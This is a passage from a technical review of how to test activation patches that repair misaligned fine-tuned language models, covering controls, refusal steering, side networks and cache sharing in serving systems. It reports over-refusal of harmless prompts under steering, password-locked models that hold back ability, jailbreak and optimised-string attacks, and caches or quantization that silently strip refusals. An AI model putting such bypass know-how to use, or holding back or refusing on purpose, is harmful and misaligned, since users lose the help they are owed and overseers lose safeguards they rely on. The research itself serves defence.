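Generating and judging text is slow, so researchers usually use a quicker score to search for patches. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the safe answer minus that of the unsafe one. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most among the measures they compare because it changes gradually and picks up small effects, but it is also the one they mark as clearly prone to false positives when a patch breaks the model. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the unsafe answer a logit 10 higher than the safe one. A patch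 that scrambles the network until both logits are equal improves the difference by 10, even though the patched model doesn't prefer the safe answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also looking at each answer's score separately.

Measuring the probability of the safe answer among all possible tokens avoids this problem, because damage usually spreads probability over the whole vocabulary. But probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold. Increasing the answer's logit by 2 can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy doesn't reflect any change that doesn't cross the threshold, and a model with no preference still gets half of two-option questions right.

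The experiment that restored 17 attention heads in a bad-medical-advice model shows how poorly a quick score can predict the quality of written answers. On the multiple-choice questions, the base model preferred the safe answer by 25.6 logits and the patched model by 14.2. A system prompt asking for safe advice gave 12.7, and three safe example answers in the prompt gave 11.7. By this score, the patch was barely better than the system prompt, and the examples came last. But in the written answers, the patch did better than the examples, which did far better than the system prompt.

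### Self-patches and random directions

Copying the recipient's own activations back into it (a self-patch) should change nothing. This test catches many coding errors, such as a patch that writes to a different position from the one it read, but it misses errors that affect reading and writing equally. If the code counts layers from 0 and the experimenter counts from 1, the self-patch still passes, but every result is labeled with the wrong layer. The self-patch also doesn't test how the recipient responds to another model's activations.

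Adding a random vector of the same length as the patch tests whether any disturbance of that size would have worked. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used this control in a study of abstract patterns. The prompts listed groups of three arbitrary words in which the third repeated either the first or the second, and the model had to complete a new group. Without examples, Gemma 2 2B repeated the first word, as one of the two rules requires, in 1% of cases. Adding a vector computed from prompts with ten examples raised this to 86%, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%. Generic disturbance therefore cannot explain the increase.

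The control is much weaker when the experimenter removes a direction instead of adding one. A state has only a small component along a random direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, removing a random direction typically changes a state by about 1/64 of its length. Removing a direction chosen for its large average difference will usually change the state far more. If removing the chosen direction works and removing the random one does nothing, this may be only because the random removal changed the state less.

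A fairer control changes the state by the same distance as the patch does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) builds such controls for a vision model. Its replacements keep the size and position of the original change and remove only its relation to what the block computed. One version also keeps the size of the change in every channel and randomises only its sign. For patches between checkpoints, the same method could scramble the difference between the base and fine-tuned states. This control is still imperfect, because later layers may use the directions of a real patch but not those of a scrambled change of the same size.

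### Random heads and unrelated donors

The natural control for a patch on attention heads is to patch an equal number of random heads, preferably from the same layers. In Wessel's experiment, copying the outputs of 16 of the 208 heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Copying the outputs of random heads outside that set left accuracy below 1%.

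The random-head control tests whether the choice of heads matters. It doesn't isolate damage, because patching in random heads from the base model also restores some of the base model's behaviour. Doing this slightly lowered misalignment in Haseeb and Tahir's medical model, and it's unclear how much of that was repair.

Comparing the chosen heads with one random set is rarely enough. If the chosen heads are no better than average, they still have a 1 in 11 chance of outperforming ten random sets. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 requires 19 sets. Haseeb and Tahir used only ten, but the chosen heads outperformed all of them in each of three models, which is much harder to explain by luck. The comparison also needs prompts that weren't used to select the heads, because a search through hundreds of candidates will find some that happen to suit the prompts it used.

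Running the donor on a different prompt tests whether the patch carries information about the current question. Wessel compared donors whose examples used the same words as the recipient's prompt with donors that used the same rule but entirely different words. For one group of heads, the words made no difference in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on the first-word rule reached 83% either way. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, the unrelated donors produced only about 69% and 52% of the effect. Donors with the opposite rule changed the answer, so the same prompt produced the first word or the second depending on the donor, which random disturbance could not do.

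If a repair works equally well when the donor is processing an unrelated question, it may carry a general signal such as "give careful advice", or it may just be disrupting the fault. If it works only when the donor is processing the matching question, the base model may be supplying much of the answer. This test would be useful for the 17-head repair, because its donor was given every medical question.

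Another useful control is to patch in activations from a second model with the same misalignment. These differ from the recipient's own activations about as much as the base model's do, but they should not make the recipient safer. Haseeb and Tahir came close to this test when they swapped heads between misaligned models, but they used only fixed pairs of replies, not generated text.

### The injection test and healthy models

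If a direction carries a fault, adding it to the healthy model should create the fault. In the medical-advice experiment, the experimenter ran this injection test with the same single direction used in the removal test, adding it to the base model at layer 15 at half the length of the model's own state. The base model's preference for the safe option fell from +25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random vector of the same length only lowered it to +19.9. By this score, the direction removed the base model's safety almost completely, and the effect was specific to that direction.

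The written answers to 15 questions gave a different picture:

| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model plus random vector | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Base model plus the direction | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model with the direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Nine answers stayed safe under the direction and 12 under the random vector, but the direction produced only one more unsafe answer. A difference of −0.2 logits means that the model gave the two options nearly equal probability, which doesn't show that it would write the unsafe one in an open-ended answer. At higher strengths the random vector destroyed the preference too, so those results aren't evidence about the direction.

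The experimenter thinks adding the direction fails to create the fault because fine-tuning rearranged features the base model already had and left nothing compact to add. That is plausible, but the injection could also fail for other reasons, such as the fault needing changes in several layers at once. Wang and colleagues did cause misalignment in GPT-4o by adding a single feature. A repair can still be valid when injection fails, because a part can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient.

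A related check applies the repair to a model that doesn't need it. If that model gets worse, the patch is doing damage that its effect on the faulty model may hide. This check is simple when the patch uses a stored reference value. Le and colleagues applied their grafts to locked programming models that had received the password and so already answered properly. The share of programs that passed the tests fell by at most 4 percentage points in the three specialised models, but by 22 in the general-purpose Qwen3-4B, which is a clear sign of damage.

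When the donor is the base model, it can't also be the recipient in this check, because copying its activations into itself changes nothing and the check will always pass. The recipient has to be a second fine-tuned model with similar training and no fault, such as the benign medical model that Haseeb and Tahir used. After the patch, that model should keep both its good behavior and its new skill. The check will miss damage that occurs only in combination with the faulty model's own changes.

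### Forced choices and coherent text

Le and colleagues also show that a patch can recover the right answer while leaving the rest of the reply incoherent. They tested a published model that had both a password lock and circuit-breaking, a training method that redirects the model's activations on every pass. Their graft recovered 89% of the accuracy gap when scored by the logits of the answer letters, and 94 to 99% when the model generated its answer. But the surrounding text was largely incoherent, with a coherence score of 0.45, compared with about 1.0 when the model received the password. The recovery was 35% when counting only coherent output.

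The same procedure on published models with a plain lock gave fully coherent text, so the test itself wasn't causing the incoherence. The result also shows that experimenters have to assess the whole generated reply, not just extract the answer letter from it.

Incoherence can also distort the misalignment rate. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are misaligned, and a patch turns half of all replies into nonsense without changing the others. About 20 misaligned replies remain, so the rate appears to have halved, but it is still about 40% among coherent replies. The rate among coherent replies can mislead too, because it falls if the patch garbles mainly the replies that would have been misaligned. It's best to report the numbers of aligned, misaligned, incoherent and refused replies separately.

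A language model can judge whether replies are coherent, and counting repeated phrases detects loops without needing a model as judge. Any loops need to be compared with the unpatched model's output, because some models repeat themselves even when nothing is wrong. Le and colleagues' multiple-choice models do this after writing a single letter, because of the format they were trained on. In Loos and Eberle's parsing task, however, patching caused the loops. Neither check detects a reply that is fluent but wrong or irrelevant.

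### Capability tests and local damage

A capability test should detect a patch that makes the model worse in general, but accuracy can be too coarse a measure for this. The 17-head patch raised the margin of the correct answers on school science questions by 4.3 logits, while accuracy stayed at its ceiling of 100%.

Capability tests also miss changes in a model's character. The same experimenter switched off components of a chat model to find which ones contribute to sycophancy. Three heads in the first layer had the largest effects and passed the science check, but switching them off individually reduced agreeable answers on a personality test from 99% to 51%, 57% and 82%. In another test, the experimenter switched off 17 components chosen to reduce sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together. The share of answers that matched psychopathy rose from 9% to 35%, while the control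 score fell by only 7 points. Both tests used two-choice questions on a single model, so the result may not hold for written replies, but it is a reason to measure some traits the patch isn't meant to change.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built a test for damage to behaviour close to the one being repaired. They collected 15,314 harmful prompts from public datasets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), ran the prompts on eight open models, and kept the cases where a model had given usable harmful help. After automatic ranking and manual review, they had 50 failures per model, 400 in all.

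For each failure, another language model writes 29 related prompts. Nineteen make the same harmful request in a different form, using paraphrase, translation, spelling mistakes, or changes to punctuation or capitalization. Five harmless prompts copy the structure of the original, and five more use its harmful words in an innocent context. After a good repair, the model should refuse the original prompt and its harmful variants and still answer the harmless ones.

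Canesse and colleagues applied this to four steering methods that encourage refusal. AST adds a refusal direction to every prompt, while CAST adds it only when the activations meet a condition. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength according to how harmful the prompt seems, and AlphaSteer learns a correction that should leave harmless prompts unaffected. The table gives percentages for two of the four main models, including accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

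| | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: harmless not refused | Llama 8B: MMLU | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: harmless not refused | Gemma 4B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
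| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |

On Llama, CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, yet the model refused over a quarter of the harmless prompts. On Gemma, AlphaSteer lowered MMLU by 10 points but did little damage on the harmless prompts, so neither test can replace the other. Even without steering, Llama refused 31% of the harmful prompts, although every set had started from a request it had answered. Small changes of wording alone can therefore make a failure disappear, and someone who tests a patch on a single reworded prompt might credit the patch for a refusal that the rewording caused.

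The test scores only whether a reply is a refusal, so a looping or nonsensical reply to a harmless prompt counts as a success. It therefore needs an added coherence check. The automatic classifier agreed with human annotators on 92.6% of 202 replies. It missed refusals more often than it mislabeled other replies as refusals, so the test slightly understates the damage. Canesse and colleagues did not test patches between checkpoints. A version for misaligned models would combine paraphrases of the prompts that draw harmful replies with harmless questions on the same subjects. It would also compare the quality of the patched and unpatched models' answers, because the main fault of misaligned models is bad advice, not a failure to refuse.

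### Whether the fine-tuned skill survives

A patch that turned the recipient completely into the base model would pass tests of school science or general knowledge. The most important test for a developer is therefore whether the patched model can still do what fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

One can measure retention in the same way as the recovered fraction. If $s$ is the score on the trained skill, the retained share is

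$$K = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{donor}}}{s_{\text{recipient}} - s_{\text{donor}}}$$

If the base model formats 10% of records correctly, the fine-tuned model 90% and the patched model 70%, then $K = 60/80$, or 75%.

Randomly routing requests between the two models is a simple baseline for comparison. Sending a random 40% of requests to the base model and the rest to the fine-tuned one removes, on average, 40% of the gap in misalignment and keeps 60% of the skill. Whatever the split, the two shares add up to 100%. A patch that removes 80% of the gap and keeps 20% of the skill is therefore no better than random routing. Only a sum well above 100% shows that the patch separates the fault from the skill.

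Most of the repair experiments on misaligned models cannot be used to calculate $K$. A suitable test model would learn both a useful skill and the fault during the same fine-tuning. Even if $K$ were high, the patch might have removed other wanted effects of fine-tuning that nobody scored, such as a tone or a format.

### Varying the dose

Patching at one strength shows the effect at only that strength, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that the usual choices are arbitrary. Setting a component to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt removes a different amount of signal, and the amount varies from prompt to prompt. Small differences in strength can change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), by Fred Zhang and Nanda, in which a model can still recover the correct answer when its embeddings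 receive only slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues had added.

For a patch between checkpoints, the experimenter can raise the mixing weight $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and measure the fault, the coherence and the trained skill at each step, for the real patch and a size-matched control. If the patch repairs the model, the fault should decline while coherence holds, and the control should have little effect. If coherence falls along with the fault, or the control produces the same curve, the patch is probably damaging the model.

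The curve's shape depends on the measure. Le and colleagues found a threshold in accuracy, whereas Ahmad and colleagues found a nearly linear response in logits. Both findings may be correct, since accuracy rises suddenly when a steadily changing logit difference crosses zero. Plotting both measures would show whether the network itself has a threshold.

There is little reason to go beyond $\alpha = 1$. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the trend stopped being linear once they pushed the signal past its opposite value. Liu and Chen scaled trained directions by factors of up to four, and in their two Pythia models, the more easily detected types of hidden pathway dominated 39 to 63% of the resulting successes on the "he" or "she" task. A dose sweep can't detect damage that comes with the patch at every strength, such as a skill that declines in step with the fault.

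### A minimum protocol

The order below puts cheap checks first, so that a failure saves the cost of the later ones.

1. Patch the recipient with its own activations and require identical logits. Then patch all positions after the last layer and require the donor's output, apart from small differences in the final normalisation and output matrix.
2. Divide the prompts into two sets. Use one to choose the layer, heads, direction and dose, and keep the other for the final test.
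3. Measure the base model, the unpatched fine-tuned model and the fine-tuned model with a few good examples in its prompt. If the examples work as well as the patch, there is no need for a patch.
4. Generate full replies at several doses. Hide the conditions from the judge and count aligned, misaligned, incoherent and refused replies, with loops listed separately.
5. Run at least 19 matched controls of the same size and in the same layers, plus a donor on unrelated prompts. Stop if the real patch does not clearly outperform them on the written replies.
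6. Apply the patch to a benign fine-tuned model and look for any decline.
7. Test paraphrases of the failing prompts, harmless prompts that resemble them, general knowledge and a few traits that should stay the same.
8. Measure the trained skill and compare the sum of recovery and retention with 100%.
9. Repeat everything on a second training run and, if possible, a second model family.

The last step matters. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three published steering methods, two of them based on activation patching, on up to 36 models from 14 families. The original studies had used only a handful of models. Many of the other models did not improve, and some got worse, even after extensive tuning.

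Small samples limit every comparison in the list. In the injection test, 9 of 15 answers stayed safe with the direction and 12 of 15 with the random vector. If the true rate were 70% for both, two samples of 15 would still differ by three or more answers about a third of the time. If the true rates were 60% and 80%, a test at the usual 5% significance level would need about 82 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same questions in both conditions can reduce this to about 40 at best, if every question answered safely with the direction is also answered safely with the random vector.

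Measuring rare outcomes takes far more questions. Distinguishing a rate of 1 unsafe answer in 15 from 2 in 15 requires roughly 320 questions per condition, and showing that a patched model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of cases requires about 300 with no failures. These figures assume the questions are independent. Haseeb and Tahir sampled 16 replies to each of nine prompts. Repeated sampling measures the model's behavior on those prompts more precisely but adds much less evidence about its behavior on new ones.

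## Running a patched model in practice

A developer who can patch activations from a base model into a fine-tuned one could serve the base model instead. The base model doesn't have the fault that fine-tuning introduced, and it needs no patching code. Patching is worthwhile only if the developer wants to keep something else from fine-tuning that the base model lacks.

To justify running a patch, the developer needs to show that the base model, even with a few good examples in its prompt, is clearly worse at the skill than the fine-tuned model. The patched model must also keep most of the improvement and lose most of the fault. Finally, the patch should outperform a router that sends requests in the training subject to the fine-tuned model and all others to the base model, because such a router might remove much of a model's emergent misalignment while running only one model per request.

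In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the safety-trained chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on ordinary task data and tested them on twelve tasks. Fine-tuning raised Llama's average accuracy from 47.7% to 69.3%, but it also raised its rate of harmful replies to dangerous requests from 4.0% to 22.4%.

The base model may be a better substitute than the averages suggest. Llama's base version scored 39% on yes-or-no questions and 45% on a task with two options, both worse than guessing. It was probably answering in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt might fix that. On school science questions, fine-tuning lowered the score from 87.7% to 86.6%, so the base model is the better choice for a developer who needs only that task.

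### What each kind of patch costs

Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at two bytes each. Loading a separate base model alongside the fine-tuned one doubles this. A rank-32 LoRA adapter on all the linear layers adds only about 84 million weights, or 0.17 GB. Since a LoRA fine-tuned model and its base share all other weights, the two fit in 16.2 GB for any patch.

The simplest software runs both models in full on every token, which doubles the computation. More efficient software would skip any layer whose output isn't needed. The table gives estimates of how much computation the main patches would take with that software in a 32-layer model.

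| What comes from the base model | Weights if fully fine-tuned | Layers run per prompt token | Layers run per reply token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 GB | 32 | 32 |
| State after layer 20, prompt and reply | 16 GB | 32 | 32 |
| State after layer 20, reply only | 26 GB | 52 | 32 |
| Some heads up to layer 20, prompt and reply | 26 GB | 52 | 52 |
| Cache for the whole prompt | 32 GB | 32 | 32 |
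| Cache for a fixed text before the user's message | 16 GB | 32 | 32 |

Restoring the state at every position requires no extra computation because it is equivalent to running a network with base layers below the patch and fine-tuned layers above it. With the reply-only patch from *BLOCK-EM*, the fine-tuned lower layers must still process the prompt, but the software can skip them during the reply.

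Patching only a few heads changes the model least, but it takes the most computation because the fine-tuned model's lower layers have to run alongside the base model's. The 17-head repair, whose highest patched layer was 19 of 28, would need about 70% more computation per token. The base model also needs its own cache. In Llama-3.1-8B, a full cache takes 131 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens uses about 1 GB, and caching 20 base layers would add 0.66 GB.

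These counts don't directly determine waiting time. When few people are using a model, how fast it generates text depends mostly on how fast the hardware can read the weights from memory. With a LoRA pair, the hardware can read the shared weights once for both runs, so the base run might add little delay. On a busy server, the extra arithmetic would reduce the number of users the server can handle.

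With a whole-prompt cache patch, the base model processes the prompt and the fine-tuned model generates the reply. This takes about as much computation as running one model, and the two models can run on different machines if the network can transfer the cache quickly.

Restoring only the tokens before the user's message takes even less compute and memory, because an operator can compute their keys and values once for each system prompt and then unload the base model. The keys and values for 50 tokens take up less than 7 megabytes. However, this patch doesn't restore the template tokens after the user's message, which carried much of the misalignment in Loos and Eberle's models. Each further turn adds more of these tokens.

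### Predicting the base model's states

A learned map could estimate the base model's state from the fine-tuned model's, so the base model would not have to run. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 numbers per state, a linear map at one layer has 16.8 million weights, about 0.2% of the model's size. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) trained maps between the activations of base and fine-tuned models and used them to switch between the two behaviours.

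Such a map takes only the fine-tuned model's state as input, so it can't restore information that the fine-tuned lower layers have discarded. It could also fit well on average and still miss what matters for the answer, as happened in Zhang and Xin's failed transfer between two Pythia models.

Mapping one model's attention cache into another's can raise or lower accuracy. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) proposed a linear map that lets one model continue from the cache of a differently sized model in the same family. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) adapted the map to successive versions of the same model. The updated model received its predecessor's cache, either directly or through the map, and had to look up values in a long list. In one update of DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), the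 map raised accuracy from 31% to 40% on prompts of 32,000 tokens but lowered it from 96% to 92% on prompts of 2,000. In an update of the larger V4.1-Flash, it lowered accuracy from 61% to 40% on prompts of 512,000 tokens.

These maps are meant to convert the base model's cache into the one the fine-tuned model would have computed, which is the wrong direction for a repair. A perfect map of this kind would bring the fault back. A repair needs a map from fine-tuned activations to base ones, fitted on prompts that trigger the fault.

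### A side network that refuses harmful requests

HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned model's activations alone and adds a small network that decides whether the model should answer at all. Setting it up for a new fine-tuned model takes three steps:

1. Run the model on 50 prompts from its own task and average its state at each layer.
2. Feed these averages to a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The result is a side network with 3 to 4% as many parameters as the model.
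3. Attach the side network, which reads the model's states on each prompt and gives a score between 0 and 1. Prompts above 0.5 get a refusal, and the unmodified fine-tuned model answers the others.

The setup takes less than a minute and doesn't involve the base model. Training the hypernetwork takes far more work. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 18 datasets, trained a side network for each resulting model, and then trained the hypernetwork to reproduce these side networks from the models' states. They tested it on models fine-tuned on datasets left out of its training.

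| | Llama: task accuracy | Llama: harmful replies | Qwen: task accuracy | Qwen: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.7% | 4.0% | 53.4% | 3.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 69.3% | 22.4% | 73.0% | 19.2% |
| Retrained on one safety example | 54.0% | 0.7% | 66.6% | 4.9% |
| HyperSafe | 68.5% | 0.1% | 72.8% | 0.1% |

The table shows harmful replies to one of three sets of dangerous requests. Across all three sets, the fine-tuned models gave harmful replies 19 to 31% of the time on average, and with HyperSafe no model exceeded 1%. On average, HyperSafe kept 96% of Llama's improvement on the tasks and 99% of Qwen's. Some losses were larger. For example, Llama's score for sorting news articles by topic fell from 94.1% to 90.6%. Side networks generated for LoRA models also worked on fully fine-tuned versions, lowering harmful replies from 14.6% to 0.1% on average.

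HyperSafe is more successful than any of the activation patches by these measures, but it solves an easier problem. It detects dangerous requests, but a misaligned model can also give a dangerous answer to a harmless request, such as one for ways to make money quickly, which the side network should not block. The safe prompts in the tests were ordinary task questions, so the results don't show how often HyperSafe would refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

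### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

Another way to avoid running the base model is to take one direction from it and edit the fine-tuned weights permanently. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, did this with the base model's refusal direction $r$. If $W$ is an output matrix of an attention or feed-forward block in the fine-tuned model, the edited matrix is

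$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that lies in the directions most active when the model processes harmful requests. If the block used to output $h$, it now outputs

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r \cdot \Pi h)\, r$$

The edit therefore pushes harder towards refusal when the output already resembles outputs for harmful requests, and should barely affect harmless requests. For the same reason, it can only amplify a signal that remains after fine-tuning. If $r \cdot \Pi h$ is zero, the edit changes nothing, whereas setting a coordinate to a reference value would still work.

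In a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical text, the layer's contribution along the refusal direction survived but was about a quarter weaker than in the base model. Almost none of this loss came from the layer's own weights, so earlier layers must have caused it. Before adding $\Pi$, Chhabra and colleagues compared the base model's refusal direction with the fine-tuned model's own. An attack that appends an optimised string to the request succeeded in 4% of cases instead of 31% when they used the base model's direction, and in 25% when they used the fine-tuned model's. Du and colleagues had less success with base models' refusal directions, but those models had no safety training.

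The full method worked much better on Gemma-2-9B than on Llama-2-7B. In a Gemma model fine-tuned on finance, the success rate of the same attack fell from 66% to 1%, and harmful replies to dangerous financial requests fell from 72% to 7%. In the Llama finance model, the attack's success rate fell only from 62% to 47%, and another attack, which manipulates how the model samples words, succeeded in 29% of cases both before and after. Accuracy on questions in the models' own subjects changed by at most about 3 percentage points. Refusals of harmless requests changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, while adding a refusal vector to the activations raised them by about 90 points. The researchers tuned the strength and the number of directions in $\Pi$ separately for each model, so results on a new model may be worse without similar tuning.

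The edited model takes the usual amount of compute to run, and the developer needs the base model only once. But the method restores refusals, so, like HyperSafe, it doesn't address bad answers to harmless questions.

### Transferring the change at the output

*Logit Grafting* (2026) describes a method that doesn't touch internal activations. It takes the difference between the token scores of a small post-trained model and its base version, and adds this to a larger model's scores as it generates:

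$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{small, post-trained}} - z_{\text{small, base}})$$

The method multiplies each token's probability under the large model by the ratio of its probabilities under the two small models, raised to the power $\alpha$, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Adding the difference in token scores between a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models to the scores of a 7-billion-parameter base model closed 84 to 92% of the accuracy gap to the fully post-trained 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics tests. The two small models add 3 billion parameters, about 43% of the large model's size. Because the method uses only token scores, the models can differ in width and even come from different families, as long as their vocabularies can be matched.

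For a repair, applying the method to the fine-tuned model and its own base model gives

$$z = z_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{base}} - z_{\text{fine-tuned}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is exactly the base model, and smaller values weaken the skill and the fault together. To weaken only the fault, a developer would need a pair of small models that differ only in the fault. An activation patch can be more selective because it can leave some layers or positions unpatched.

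The difference between the small models changed only 4 to 13% of the generated tokens, mostly where the model was uncertain which token came next. If faults are equally concentrated at uncertain tokens, software might save computation by running a second model only at those tokens. A decode-time activation patch can't easily do this, because the base model has to process every token to keep its cache up to date.

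### Cache sharing in serving systems

Companies that serve many fine-tuned models have a different reason to move caches between them, which is to save time. Computing the keys and values of a long prompt takes a lot of compute, and several models often process the same text. Liu and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B takes 4 seconds to process a 40,000-token prompt, but only 0.08 seconds to reuse an existing cache. When a fine-tuned model reuses the cache of the model it was fine-tuned from, this is a prompt-only patch.

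Liu and colleagues found that reusing a whole cache reduced accuracy too much, so their system, DroidSpeak, recomputes some layers with the receiving model's weights. The recomputation starts from the other model's residual-stream state at the first of these layers, which makes it a residual-stream patch. In one pair of models, the layers sensitive to reuse were 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27. Recomputing all of layers 16 to 27 gave a lower error than recomputing only the sensitive ones, because each separate group of recomputed layers has to start from the other model's state again. These states also have to be stored, and they can take up twice as much space as the cache in Llama-3-8B and four times as much in Llama-3.1-70B. In the results presented at the NSDI conference in 2026, DroidSpeak processed prompts up to about 3.1 times faster, with a negligible loss of quality.

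Liu and colleagues' search could be adapted to repairs. It finds the layers in which the receiving model needs its own keys and values to do its task well. A developer could leave those layers fine-tuned, restore the base model's cache in the others, and check whether the fault disappears. The search was tested only on task quality, so it isn't clear how often this would work.

Tao and colleagues found smaller losses when updated models used their predecessors' complete caches. On HotpotQA, where Liu and colleagues had seen large losses, the updated DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell only from 69.3 to 66.3. Tao and colleagues' models are much larger, and successive versions of one model probably differ less than models fine-tuned for different jobs. The speed gain depended on prompt length. Replies to HotpotQA questions, with about 14,000 tokens of context, began 5 times sooner, but with 1,700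 tokens, loading the stored cache took longer than computing a new one.

Small average losses can hide many changed answers. In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash update, on lookups in 32,000-token prompts, using the old cache improved the average by correcting 24 of the new model's wrong answers, but it also made 13 of the 49 correct answers wrong. These tests extend the evidence on prompt-only patches to models with up to 750 billion parameters, though only for retrieval and question answering.

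Serving software can also mix caches by accident. An inference engine normally keeps a separate cache for each LoRA adapter, but storage shared between machines often labels entries only by their tokens and the model's name, as Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*. They trained two adapters to give opposite labels to film reviews. When one received the other's cache, its accuracy fell from 94% to 64%, with no error message. In a related test, replacing only the first quarter of the prompt's cache (33 tokens) lowered accuracy from 92% to 76%, and replacing more made no further difference.

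A patched LoRA pair is especially prone to this mistake because donor and recipient process identical tokens under the same model name. If the base run reads stored keys and values that the fine-tuned model computed, the patch copies the fault back into the fine-tuned model and appears not to work. Song and colleagues fixed the problem by adding the adapter's identity to the label, with no measurable delay. Operators should therefore repeat the check that a full last-layer patch reproduces the base model on the production system, with shared storage on.

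Fine-tuning can also be designed around a shared cache. *ICaRus* (2026) freezes the part of the model that computes keys and values and trains only the part that turns them into output, so every fine-tuned version produces the same cache. This would prevent a fault from spreading through altered prompt representations. But training might build the fault into the output part instead, much as misalignment returned in *BLOCK-EM* after the penalty blocked its usual route.

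### When the base model is the less safe one

Serving a fine-tuned model with a base model's cache can remove either unintended behaviour or intended safeguards, as Loos and Eberle point out. Doing so made Zhao and colleagues' misaligned models safer because the base model had safety training. Lin and colleagues' *To cache or not to cache* (2026) used caches from pretrained models without safety training, and most of the models that received them became more harmful.

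Which model is safer can depend on the kind of harm, so a developer has to compare them on each kind. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model to refuse a newly discovered jailbreak, and the same training makes its financial advice reckless. Restoring the base model's states might fix the advice but make the model vulnerable to the jailbreak again. The same could happen by accident during an ordinary update if the new version reads the old version's caches.

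Task scores might not reveal the loss. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou studied eleven models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, whose caches were compressed to fewer bits, a common way to save memory. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, got only 3% worse. The cause was different because the cache came from the same model, but an operator who checked only the usual quality measures would have missed the change. Researchers tested DroidSpeak and the DeepSeek updates for accuracy and speed but not refusals, so they could have missed a similar change.
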